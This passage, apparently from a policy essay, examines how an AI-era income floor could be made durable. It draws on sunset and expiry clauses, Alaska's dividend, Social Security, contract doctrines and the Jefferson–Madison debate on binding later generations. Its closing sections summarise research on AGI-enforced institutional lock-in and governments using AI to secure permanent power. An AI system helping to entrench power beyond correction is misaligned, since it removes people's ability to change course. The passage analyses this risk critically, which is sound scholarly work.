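| Workers keep getting 45% of output | 135 | 165 | 135 |

The penalty in the second row comes from O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a guide to legal tools for deals made before advanced AI arrives. The guide suggests that a contract could make the stronger side pay heavily if talks fail. In the last two rows, a new deal would add nothing to what the two sides can share, so the workers can refuse to accept less. These three rows assume that a court or government can still make the owners pay.

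Moorhouse's Forethought essay discusses staged renegotiation between great powers. A first deal might cover only the resources they are likely to use within 20 years, and commit them to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This limits the harm if the first deal proves foolish. But if one side has pulled ahead by then, the new terms will reflect its greater power, and the early agreement will have lost much of its benefit.

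Moorhouse adds that a known expiry date can set off a race to enter the talks in the strongest possible position, and that the original deal may break down before it expires. In the example above, if the deal is going to lapse, owners save 1 unit at renewal for every 2 units they add to what they can produce alone. They could therefore profit from buying machines that added nothing to joint output. If the old payment continued by default, the same machines would save them nothing.

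An agreement can also have a review date without an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let its members call a review conference after 30 years, partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The treaty would continue whether or not they met. No member called the conference, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining in Antarctica.

### Two tax laws with the same expiry date

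In 2017, US Republicans passed a cut in individual income taxes that was due to expire at the end of 2025. In 2021, Democrats increased tax credits for people who buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and in 2022 they extended the increase to the same date. Both parties used expiry dates partly to make their laws look cheaper in official budget estimates.

By 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. In July they made most of the income tax cuts permanent, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

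Democrats forced a 43-day government shutdown over the health credits, but the credits expired anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. A bill to extend them for three years won a 51–48 majority in the Senate in December, but it needed 60 votes. Sign-ups for 2026 then fell by more than a million, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment is Down in 2026*. The number of people with coverage could fall further, because some people who sign up never pay their premiums.

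Those 51 senators could have blocked a repeal if the credits had been permanent, but their votes were not enough to stop the credits from expiring.

### Alaska's protected fund and shrinking dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal much better than its dividend. A 1976 amendment requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund, and nobody can spend this principal without another amendment. The dividend depends on an ordinary law, which sets it at slightly more than half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years. From 1982 the legislature voted every year to release the money.

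In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022, roughly half of what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden the veto with the votes of three-quarters of its members, but it never voted on an override.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, beyond any governor's veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The amendment exempted money going into the fund from the state constitution's ban on reserving revenue for one purpose in advance, but spending the fund's income still requires a yearly vote and can be vetoed. The constitution's framers had considered reserving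 revenue this way "a fiscal evil" because it weakens elected officials' control over spending.

Legislators have since stopped following the formula. In 2025 the governor proposed dividends of about $3,900, but legislators approved $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). In 2026 Alaskans got $1,000, plus $200 because oil prices had been unexpectedly high (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

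The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025 and was paying for 50% to 60% of state operations, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Alaskans therefore still benefit from it, and some families may value better schools more than a larger dividend. But a dividend cut takes the same amount from a cleaner as from a surgeon, so it is much harder on the cleaner. Voters still have some influence, because legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020.

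### Social Security pays by default

In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Ephram Nestor, a deported pensioner, had no property right to his Social Security benefits. It reasoned that such a right would deprive the programme of the flexibility it needs as the economy changes. Nestor's benefits also differed from an annuity because they depended on his earnings record, not on how much tax he had paid. Since 1935, the law had reserved Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the programme.

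The Constitution forbids a "patently arbitrary" cut with no rational justification. This protection is weak, since the Court thought Congress could rationally refuse to support deportees.

Social Security pensions rise with prices every year, while Alaska's dividend has shrunk. One likely reason is that Social Security keeps paying unless Congress changes the law, whereas Alaskans get no dividend unless their legislature acts. The comparison is imperfect, because many retirees depend on Social Security for most of their income and Alaska lost much of its oil revenue.

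Social Security also has a hidden expiry date. Its main trust fund will probably run out in the early 2030s, and current law would then limit benefits to what the fund collects, cutting them by more than a fifth. Recipients would depend on Congress to prevent the cut, as people with health insurance credits did in 2025. If AI reduced wages, the fund would run out sooner, because most of its money comes from a tax on wages.

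### Four default rules

A one-way ratchet makes change easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, Alaska's legislators can add to the principal of the state's Permanent Fund by ordinary vote, and have added billions of dollars this way, but they cannot take that money out. A law could likewise make an entitlement floor easy to raise and hard to lower. The table compares this design with three others in a legislature of 100 members.

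| Design | If nobody acts | Votes needed to protect the payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless renewed | The payment stops | 51, or more where a minority can block bills | People have to win every renewal |
| Continue unless repealed | The same sum continues | 50 | Inflation reduces its value |
| Continue with automatic increases | The payment follows prices or output | 50 | A simple majority can still repeal it |
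| Floor that only three-quarters can lower | The floor stays | 26 | An excessive increase is hard to undo |

People who have lost most of their political influence may still be able to elect 26 legislators out of 100 when they cannot elect 51. However, those 26 could also block cuts to a floor that had become unaffordable, and legislators who know this may refuse to raise it. A formula that temporarily lowers the floor when output falls sharply would reduce this danger.

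A ratchet also needs automatic increases, or inflation will lower the real value of the floor without a vote. It has to cover indirect cuts too, such as a new tax on the payments or a stricter test of who qualifies. It usually has to be in a constitution, because a later legislature could otherwise repeal the three-quarters rule by simple majority and then cut the floor.

### Legal tools for an unpredictable future

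O'Keefe suggests writing agreements that leave some decisions to people who will know more but set limits on those decisions now, and describes five tools lawyers already use to do this.

The simplest arrangement is an option. A landowner promises, in return for $100, to sell a piece of land for $5,000 if the buyer asks within 30 days. The buyer can use that time to find out whether the land is worth the price.

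A government could similarly obtain an option to buy 10% of an AI company in 2040 at its 2026 price. If the company was worth $1 trillion in 2026 and $20 trillion in 2040, the government would pay $100 billion for shares worth $2 trillion. If the company failed, the government would buy nothing. The option would not help if the profits went to a company that did not exist in 2026.

Changed-circumstances doctrines release people from a promise when events have made it pointless or practically impossible to keep. A builder doesn't have to finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. But a promise that has only become more expensive to keep usually remains binding. In one standard example, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat 10,000 miles through the Suez Canal for a flat rate. When fighting closes the canal, the shipowner still has to sail 13,000 miles around Africa for the same price.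 The equivalent rule for treaties is so strict that, according to a legal scholar O'Keefe quotes, no country had ever won a court case with it.

This strictness would help people who had been promised 5% of a company's profits, since the company could not get out of the contract just because 5% turned out to be trillions of dollars. The company might instead argue that both sides had assumed most people would still have jobs. A careful contract would therefore state that both sides expect AI to replace most workers.

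Standards are deliberately loose terms, such as "reasonable", that courts apply to the circumstances of a dispute. They work only if a judge has something to measure the parties' conduct against. An American court accepted a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the publishing industry's normal practice showed what this meant. Another court refused to enforce a promise by a publisher and an author to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because nothing showed how hard they had to try. A promise to negotiate a fair settlement over AI wealth in 2040 could fail for the same reason.

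A renegotiation clause is more useful if it specifies what the new terms should achieve. Qatar's 1994 model contract for oil and gas exploration, for example, required both sides to seek an equitable solution that preserved the contract's economic balance if new laws affected the company's finances. The two sides may still fail to agree, since "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree", as a tribunal wrote in a 1982 case between Kuwait and an oil company.

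If the two sides cannot agree, they can let a third party decide. Arbitration suits an international deal because most countries have signed a treaty that makes arbitrators' rulings enforceable in their courts. Technical disputes may go to an expert instead. A contract that will last for decades should name a body to choose the expert, because a person named at the start may have died or gone to work for one of the parties by the time a dispute arises.

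### When the stronger side can use the flexibility

These tools may be dangerous if one company or government becomes much more powerful than everyone else. Others would then depend on it to keep its earlier promises, and its lawyers could use every loose term to avoid them. O'Keefe accepts that this risk will sometimes outweigh the benefits of flexibility. But a rigid promise can also be risky if it rests on an assumption about the economy that is unlikely to hold after AGI.

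These kinds of flexibility help different parties. Only the government could exercise its option to buy shares, so the company could not use it against the public, though it might refuse to deliver the shares. Changed-circumstances rules would mostly help the companies, because they are the ones who would want to escape a payment. A vague standard helps whichever side has more influence over the judge. Ordinary people should therefore be much more willing to accept options than vague standards.

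### What can safely stay open

One way to decide which questions to leave open is to imagine that the owners of AI will settle each one alone in 2045, after everyone else has lost their bargaining power. A question can stay open if even the owners' most selfish answer would leave people reasonably secure.

By this test, a law can leave open how much people get above the floor and which taxes pay for it, as long as the floor is defined by what people have left after tax. It can also let later governments decide how to run the programme. Intelsat's founders similarly left votes and management open, but required the definitive agreements to keep a single global system, protect members' investments and give every member a say in policy.

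The law has to fix the size of the floor and the unit that defines it, because leaving either open could make the payment worthless. It also has to fix who qualifies, since even a generous floor does not help someone whom a later government excludes, as Congress excluded Nestor. Finally, it has to specify who holds the assets, who judges disputes and what happens if talks fail. Fixing all this in 2026 would bind people not yet born, which raises a separate moral question about their consent.

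Reviews can still correct mistakes, provided the old terms continue if nobody agrees on new ones. They should start early, while employers and governments still need people. A law that took effect in 2027 could schedule reviews for 2029 and 2031. After that, legislators could improve the floor but could cut it only if three-quarters of them agreed.

Sunset clauses make more sense for concessions to the owners. If a settlement protects AI companies from further claims on their shares, that protection could end after ten years unless the legislature renews it. The companies would have to win a vote to keep it, so a deadlock would favour the public. They might well win, as European steelmakers have repeatedly won more free permits, but the public could ask for something in return each time.

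## Whether people now may bind those who come later

A floor that only three-quarters of a legislature can lower would bind people in 2060 who never voted for it. Jefferson thought nobody has a right to do that. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Someone with a usufruct may use a property and keep what it yields, but may not ruin it or leave it in debt.

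### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson argued that when a landowner dies, the land returns to society, and an heir or creditor receives it only because society's laws allow it. Those laws can make an heir pay a dead man's debts, since heir and creditor live under the same government. But no government has authority over two successive generations. Jefferson compared them to two independent nations, neither of which can incur debts that the other must pay.

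Jefferson worked out how long a law could fairly last from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a country where that many people were born every year and died at those ages. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. From then on, most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be gone. Jefferson rounded this up and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse after 19 years.

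In one of Jefferson's examples, the French borrow money from Genoa and spend it on food and drink. They pay no interest for 19 years, after which France owes 12⅝% of the loan every year forever. Jefferson doesn't explain this figure, but it is what a lender would need to earn 5% compound interest. At that rate, a debt of 100 grows to about 253 in 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12.6. The lender loses nothing and the borrowers pay almost nothing, so their successors bear the cost. A government that paid for a basic income today by borrowing against AI profits it expected after 2045 would be doing something similar.

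Jefferson anticipated the reply that later people could repeal a law they disliked. He thought repeal was too hard to be equivalent to automatic expiry, because factions and bribery can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it.

The term Jefferson set for laws also depends on how long people live. In a stable population where everyone lived to 80, half the adults alive when a law passed would be dead about 30 years later. If medicine stopped ageing, the share who had died might never reach half. Under Jefferson's formula, the law could then last forever, even if new adults came to outnumber the people who made it many times over.

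### Improvements, debts and silence

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea a great one but doubted that it would work. He pointed out that nature gave the living only the earth in its natural state, so if they also use what the dead built, they owe something in return. Some debts, such as those incurred to repel an invasion, benefit later people as well as the people who incur them. Others may benefit mainly later people, and Madison thought this was perhaps true of the United States' debt at the time. His test was that successors should not owe more than their predecessors had advanced to them, and he thought few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass it.

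Suppose people today leave data centres to their successors, along with a law that sends a fifth of the income to particular families. The law seems justified at first, because the successors keep four-fifths of the income from something they didn't build. But chips wear out within years, and by 2045 later people will have paid for nearly all the machines then running. By Madison's reasoning, their debt to the earlier generation should shrink as the original improvements disappear. Software and scientific knowledge may justify a longer-lasting charge, though it is hard to say how much of either a later generation would have produced anyway.

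Madison also feared that if every law lapsed on its expiry date, most property rights would lapse too, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight people who wanted a new one. He thought property would lose value as the date approached.

His last argument was that silence can count as consent. If it can't, everyone who comes of age would have to agree expressly to majority rule before a majority could bind them. This is a good argument against requiring express consent from each new citizen. It is weaker when people are silent because they have no realistic way to change the law. For example, thirteen of the fifty American states can block a constitutional amendment, and the thirteen least populous contain less than 5% of the population.

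In 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke published *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, which describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Burke compared the living to temporary occupants of a house, who have no right to wreck it before they pass it on. He was defending inherited institutions against revolutionaries, but his argument also implies that the unborn have a claim against the living. Someone who accepted it would object if one generation emptied a public fund to pay itself larger dividends.

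Thomas Paine answered Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791), calling governing beyond the grave the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. But he was closer to Madison on whether laws should expire. He thought an old law stays in force because the living have not repealed it, and that not repealing it passes for consent.

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine argued that landowners own only the value of their improvements and owe the community a ground rent for the land itself. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* points out that Madison had already made much the same distinction between land and improvements. Madison, however, used it to explain what the living owe the dead. Paine proposed a tax on inheritances that would pay every person in each new generation, as a right, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50.

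### Ulysses and his crew

A constitution can also give later people abilities they would otherwise lack. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework from two centuries ago should have "such enormous power over our lives today". Part of his answer is that some rules enable choices, much as grammar enables people to talk. Voters can choose a government because they don't first have to fight over how to count the votes. A generation that had to rebuild its institutions from nothing would have less time to decide anything else.

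A floor could also help later people choose. People who know they can pay the rent are freer to turn down a bad job or oppose a powerful employer. A rule that reserved 12% of AI profits for the descendants of people alive in 2026 seems less likely to help later people in this way.

In 1979, the political theorist Jon Elster popularised another defence, that a society might bind itself against its own future temptations, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt the comparison, because a society is not a single person and the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their rivals. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, adds that later generations, unlike Ulysses, inherit constraints that other people chose.

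For Tremmel, the worst case is a constitutional clause that people know is harming them and want to change but cannot. He proposes a reform commission about every 25 years, with the existing constitution staying in force while the commission works. This would give each generation a chance to object without the gap in the law that Madison feared.

### How the law limits the dead

Private law also limits how far people can bind those who come later. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a future claim on property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was created. A woman can leave a house to her son for life and then to his children when they turn 21, but she can't leave it to the first of her descendants to become a judge, because that might happen centuries later.

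Lawmakers have relaxed this rule, which has helped rich families keep fortunes in trust for much longer. England now allows 125 years for most new trusts, and Florida allows 1,000. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983. An heir to an AI fortune could therefore still be living on a trust set up in the 2020s long after a public entitlement from the same decade had expired.

Charitable trusts can generally last forever, but courts can redirect them when their purpose becomes impossible or obsolete. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to campaign against slavery and help people who had escaped it. After slavery ended, a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed people and helping poor Black residents of Boston.

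Courts are more reluctant to change a gift's terms when the gift has merely grown far larger than its donor expected. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares then worth around $10 million for charitable work in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. By the mid-1980s the gift was worth more than $300 million. The trustee wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a judge refused to allow this in 1986. A fund for a fixed group of AI claimants could also outgrow their needs and stay closed to everyone else.

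Constitutions usually let later generations amend them but require more than a simple majority. Some clauses forbid amendment altogether. Tremmel cites a study by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found such clauses in 28% of 735 past and present constitutions. These clauses protect the system of government more often than basic rights, and some protect a monarchy.

Until 1808, the US Constitution barred amendments to its clause protecting the slave trade and to its rule on direct taxes, which opponents of the Sanders bill might now invoke. The people the slave trade harmed most had no say in either provision.

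### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems since 1789, of which 518 had been replaced and another 82 suspended. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) puts the average predicted lifespan of a constitution at 19 years, exactly Jefferson's figure. Only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years.

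The match with Jefferson is a coincidence. He wanted laws to lapse because the people who made them had died, but constitutions more often fail in wars and political crises, or when a leader wants more power than the constitution allows. Lifespans also vary by region. Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, calculated in 2025 that constitutions had lasted 43 years on average in Western Europe and North America, and about 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

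Easy amendment helps a constitution survive. Norway's dates from 1814, and Norwegians had amended it 316 times by its bicentenary. Each amendment needs a two-thirds vote in a parliament elected after the amendment was proposed, so voters get a say before it passes. The US constitution is older and has only 27 amendments, but courts have reinterpreted it heavily.

Given these figures, it is risky to rely on a constitution to protect an entitlement. A constitution written in 2027 that lasted 19 years would end in 2046, perhaps just when people most needed it. A particular clause may last longer, since new constitutions often copy old ones. In Elkins and colleagues' data, the features of replacement constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with those of their predecessors. Private property often outlasts both the constitution and the clause. France has had 15 constitutions, as Tremmel notes,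 but its Napoleonic civil code, which lawmakers have amended many times, is still in force.

### Who holds the right and who pays

Jefferson's examples are mostly debts, which leave later people to repay what earlier people spent. An entitlement may instead benefit later people. A fund that pays a dividend to every living adult, for example, gives a right to people who weren't alive when it began, and can do so without charging them if its founders supplied the capital.

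Jefferson's principle of usufruct suits such a fund well, since the living would take the income and leave the principal intact for the next generation. But protecting the principal forever would break his 19-year rule and stop a generation facing war or famine from spending the money.

If the entitlement is instead a charge on later production, someone always has to pay it. An owner in 2060 who inherited a robot factory has a weak complaint about sharing its income. An owner who built the factory from savings has a stronger complaint, although they also relied on older knowledge and public institutions.

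A fixed payment can hurt even the people who receive it. Suppose the law guarantees each person 20 units of cash, but most people would rather have a medical service that costs the same and is worth 30 to them. If a minority can block the exchange, each person in the majority forgoes 10. Tremmel calls this loss "forgone welfare". A law can reduce it by letting a simple majority change the form of the entitlement, as long as an independent body confirms that nobody would fall below the floor.

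### More claimants than anyone planned for

A law that pays everyone equally at first can treat later people very differently, depending on whether it pays holders of the founders' claims or everyone alive. Suppose a fund starts with 100 people and pays out 1,000 a year, or 10 each. Sixty years later it pays out 4,000 a year, and the population is 400, including 100 immigrants and their children. If each founder received a heritable claim to a hundredth of the payout, each claim now pays 40, and people who hold no claim get nothing. If everyone alive gets an equal share, each person gets 10.

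| Person, 60 years later | Heritable founding claims | Equal share per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Only heir to two founders | 80 | 10 |
| Only heir to one founder | 40 | 10 |
| One of eight heirs to one founder | 5 | 10 |
| Immigrant or immigrant's child | 0 | 10 |

Heritable claims give larger shares to heirs from families with few children and leave newcomers with nothing. They also create a group of voters who would lose money if the law admitted anyone else. Equal shares avoid these problems, but each new person slightly reduces everyone's payment unless the fund grows as fast as the population.

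Congress made this choice for Alaska Natives in 1971, when it settled their land claims with money, land and shares in new companies. Eligible people alive on 18 December of that year typically received 100 shares in a regional company. People born later could get shares only by gift or inheritance. In 1987 Congress let the companies issue shares to those born later if existing shareholders voted for it. Some companies have done so, although this left each existing shareholder with a smaller portion, while others have not.

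Digital minds, meaning computer programs that might have experiences or interests of their own, would make the problem much harder. Nobody knows whether any program has, or ever will have, the kind of mind that gives it moral status. If some do, they too will live under a bargain they had no part in. Someone could also copy them in minutes, and if 9,600 of them joined the 400 people in the example, an equal share would fall from 10 to 0.4.

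Excluding digital minds would protect everyone else's payment, but it might deprive minds that can suffer of the electricity and computing power they need. Making all copies of a mind share one claim would limit the cost, though few people would accept the same rule for children. A floor based on need may be fairer. Guaranteeing 5 to each human and 0.1 to each digital mind would cost 2,960 in the example, well within the 4,000 available. But 20,000 digital minds would use up the money, so the law would still need to control who could create new claimants, or make the creator pay for their upkeep.

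Consent would not settle the matter either, because an owner could design digital minds to be content with nothing. Their silence would then be no evidence that the bargain was fair. Madison did not face this problem, since he could assume that nobody had chosen what the next generation would want.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

People's influence has faded after their deaths partly because they had to rely on successors with minds of their own. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this limit, allowing an institution to pursue almost any fixed purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

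An institution meant to bind later generations would first have to preserve its purpose. A written law leaves gaps, but an AI system that understood the law in detail could answer questions its drafters never considered. The institution would keep copies of the system in several places and compare them to correct errors. If five copies each had an independent 1% chance of the same error, the chance that a majority had it would be about 0.001%.

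It would also have to keep its staff loyal. AI systems that learn from experience might drift from their original goals, so the institution could restart an unchanged copy to judge hard cases and check the others. Finally, it would have to prevent invasion and rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's military and economic powers support it, or that it already dominates them. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but that doesn't mean anyone is likely to build it.

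In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers it fairly likely that some events that could easily have gone differently will affect how good the future is for as long as civilisation lasts. An AGI might enforce a constitution and settle disputes by reloading the original copy of itself, as if Americans could still consult Madison and Hamilton. Rulers might live indefinitely or choose their successors' values.

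A government might gain permanent control in stages, securing ten years in power, using them to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If that risk is 10% in every period, the government has only about a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, which would cover more than ten million years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of never losing power is about 81%.

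One objection to Finnveden and colleagues' argument is that backup copies of an AI system may share a flaw. A mistaken argument might persuade the system to reinterpret its purpose, and might persuade every copy just as easily. The institution could ban that kind of reasoning, but it would first have to recognise it. Finnveden and colleagues' argument also requires people to learn how to give AI systems reliable goals. They think this is feasible with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods.

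The usual objection to MacAskill is that history has been in constant flux, so any effect people have now will fade. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that societies must settle. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That matters for claims about permanent lock-in, but it wouldn't help anyone waiting for a payment in 2060. Hanson also points out that MacAskill's remedy for another kind of lock-in, caused by cultural competition, requires a central power strong enough to stop change, which is itself dangerous.

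An AGI that enforced an entitlement could prevent broken promises, because owners could neither bribe it nor wait for it to die. But it would also preserve every mistake in the law, including a definition of "person" that left out beings who mattered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. This would protect later people's power to choose, as Holmes wants, if the vote included them.

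### If nobody makes a rule

The best reply to Jefferson is that later people are bound whether or not people now create an entitlement. He notes in his letter that if a society has no rules for dividing land, "the first occupants" will take it. If nobody creates an entitlement before AI does most paid work, other people will already own the machines when a person born in 2040 comes along, and that person won't have consented to those property rights either. MacAskill gives an extreme version in which the first groups to reach other star systems keep them indefinitely because attackers can't dislodge them.

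This reply could justify too much. A king could defend hereditary monarchy by saying that without it his subjects would have some other ruler they hadn't chosen. Both options bind people, but that doesn't make them equally good, so an entitlement still has to be better for later people than the distribution they would otherwise inherit.

A second difficulty is that an entrenched floor seems to leave later people less free, because changing it would need a larger majority, while ordinary majorities can usually change tax and property laws. But constitutions already protect property. In the United States, repealing the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation for seized property would need the approval of three-quarters of the states. A floor with similar protection would give people without property a safeguard comparable to the one owners already have.

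The harm a mistake would do also matters. Suppose ten people in a population of 100 own machines that produce 1,000 a year, and a floor pays everyone 2 a year. If the owners share the cost equally, each is left with 82 instead of 100. If the floor is a mistake, each owner loses 18 a year until three-quarters of the legislature agrees to remove it. If leaving it out is the mistake, the other 90 people have nothing until they can persuade a majority to act against the owners.

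These numbers favour a modest floor, but they would be different if the floor took most of what the owners produced or discouraged them from building machines. The reply also doesn't support giving everyone alive in 2027 claims they can pass on to their heirs, because the founders' families would have taken the fund before later people arrived, just as the first occupants in Jefferson's letter take the land.
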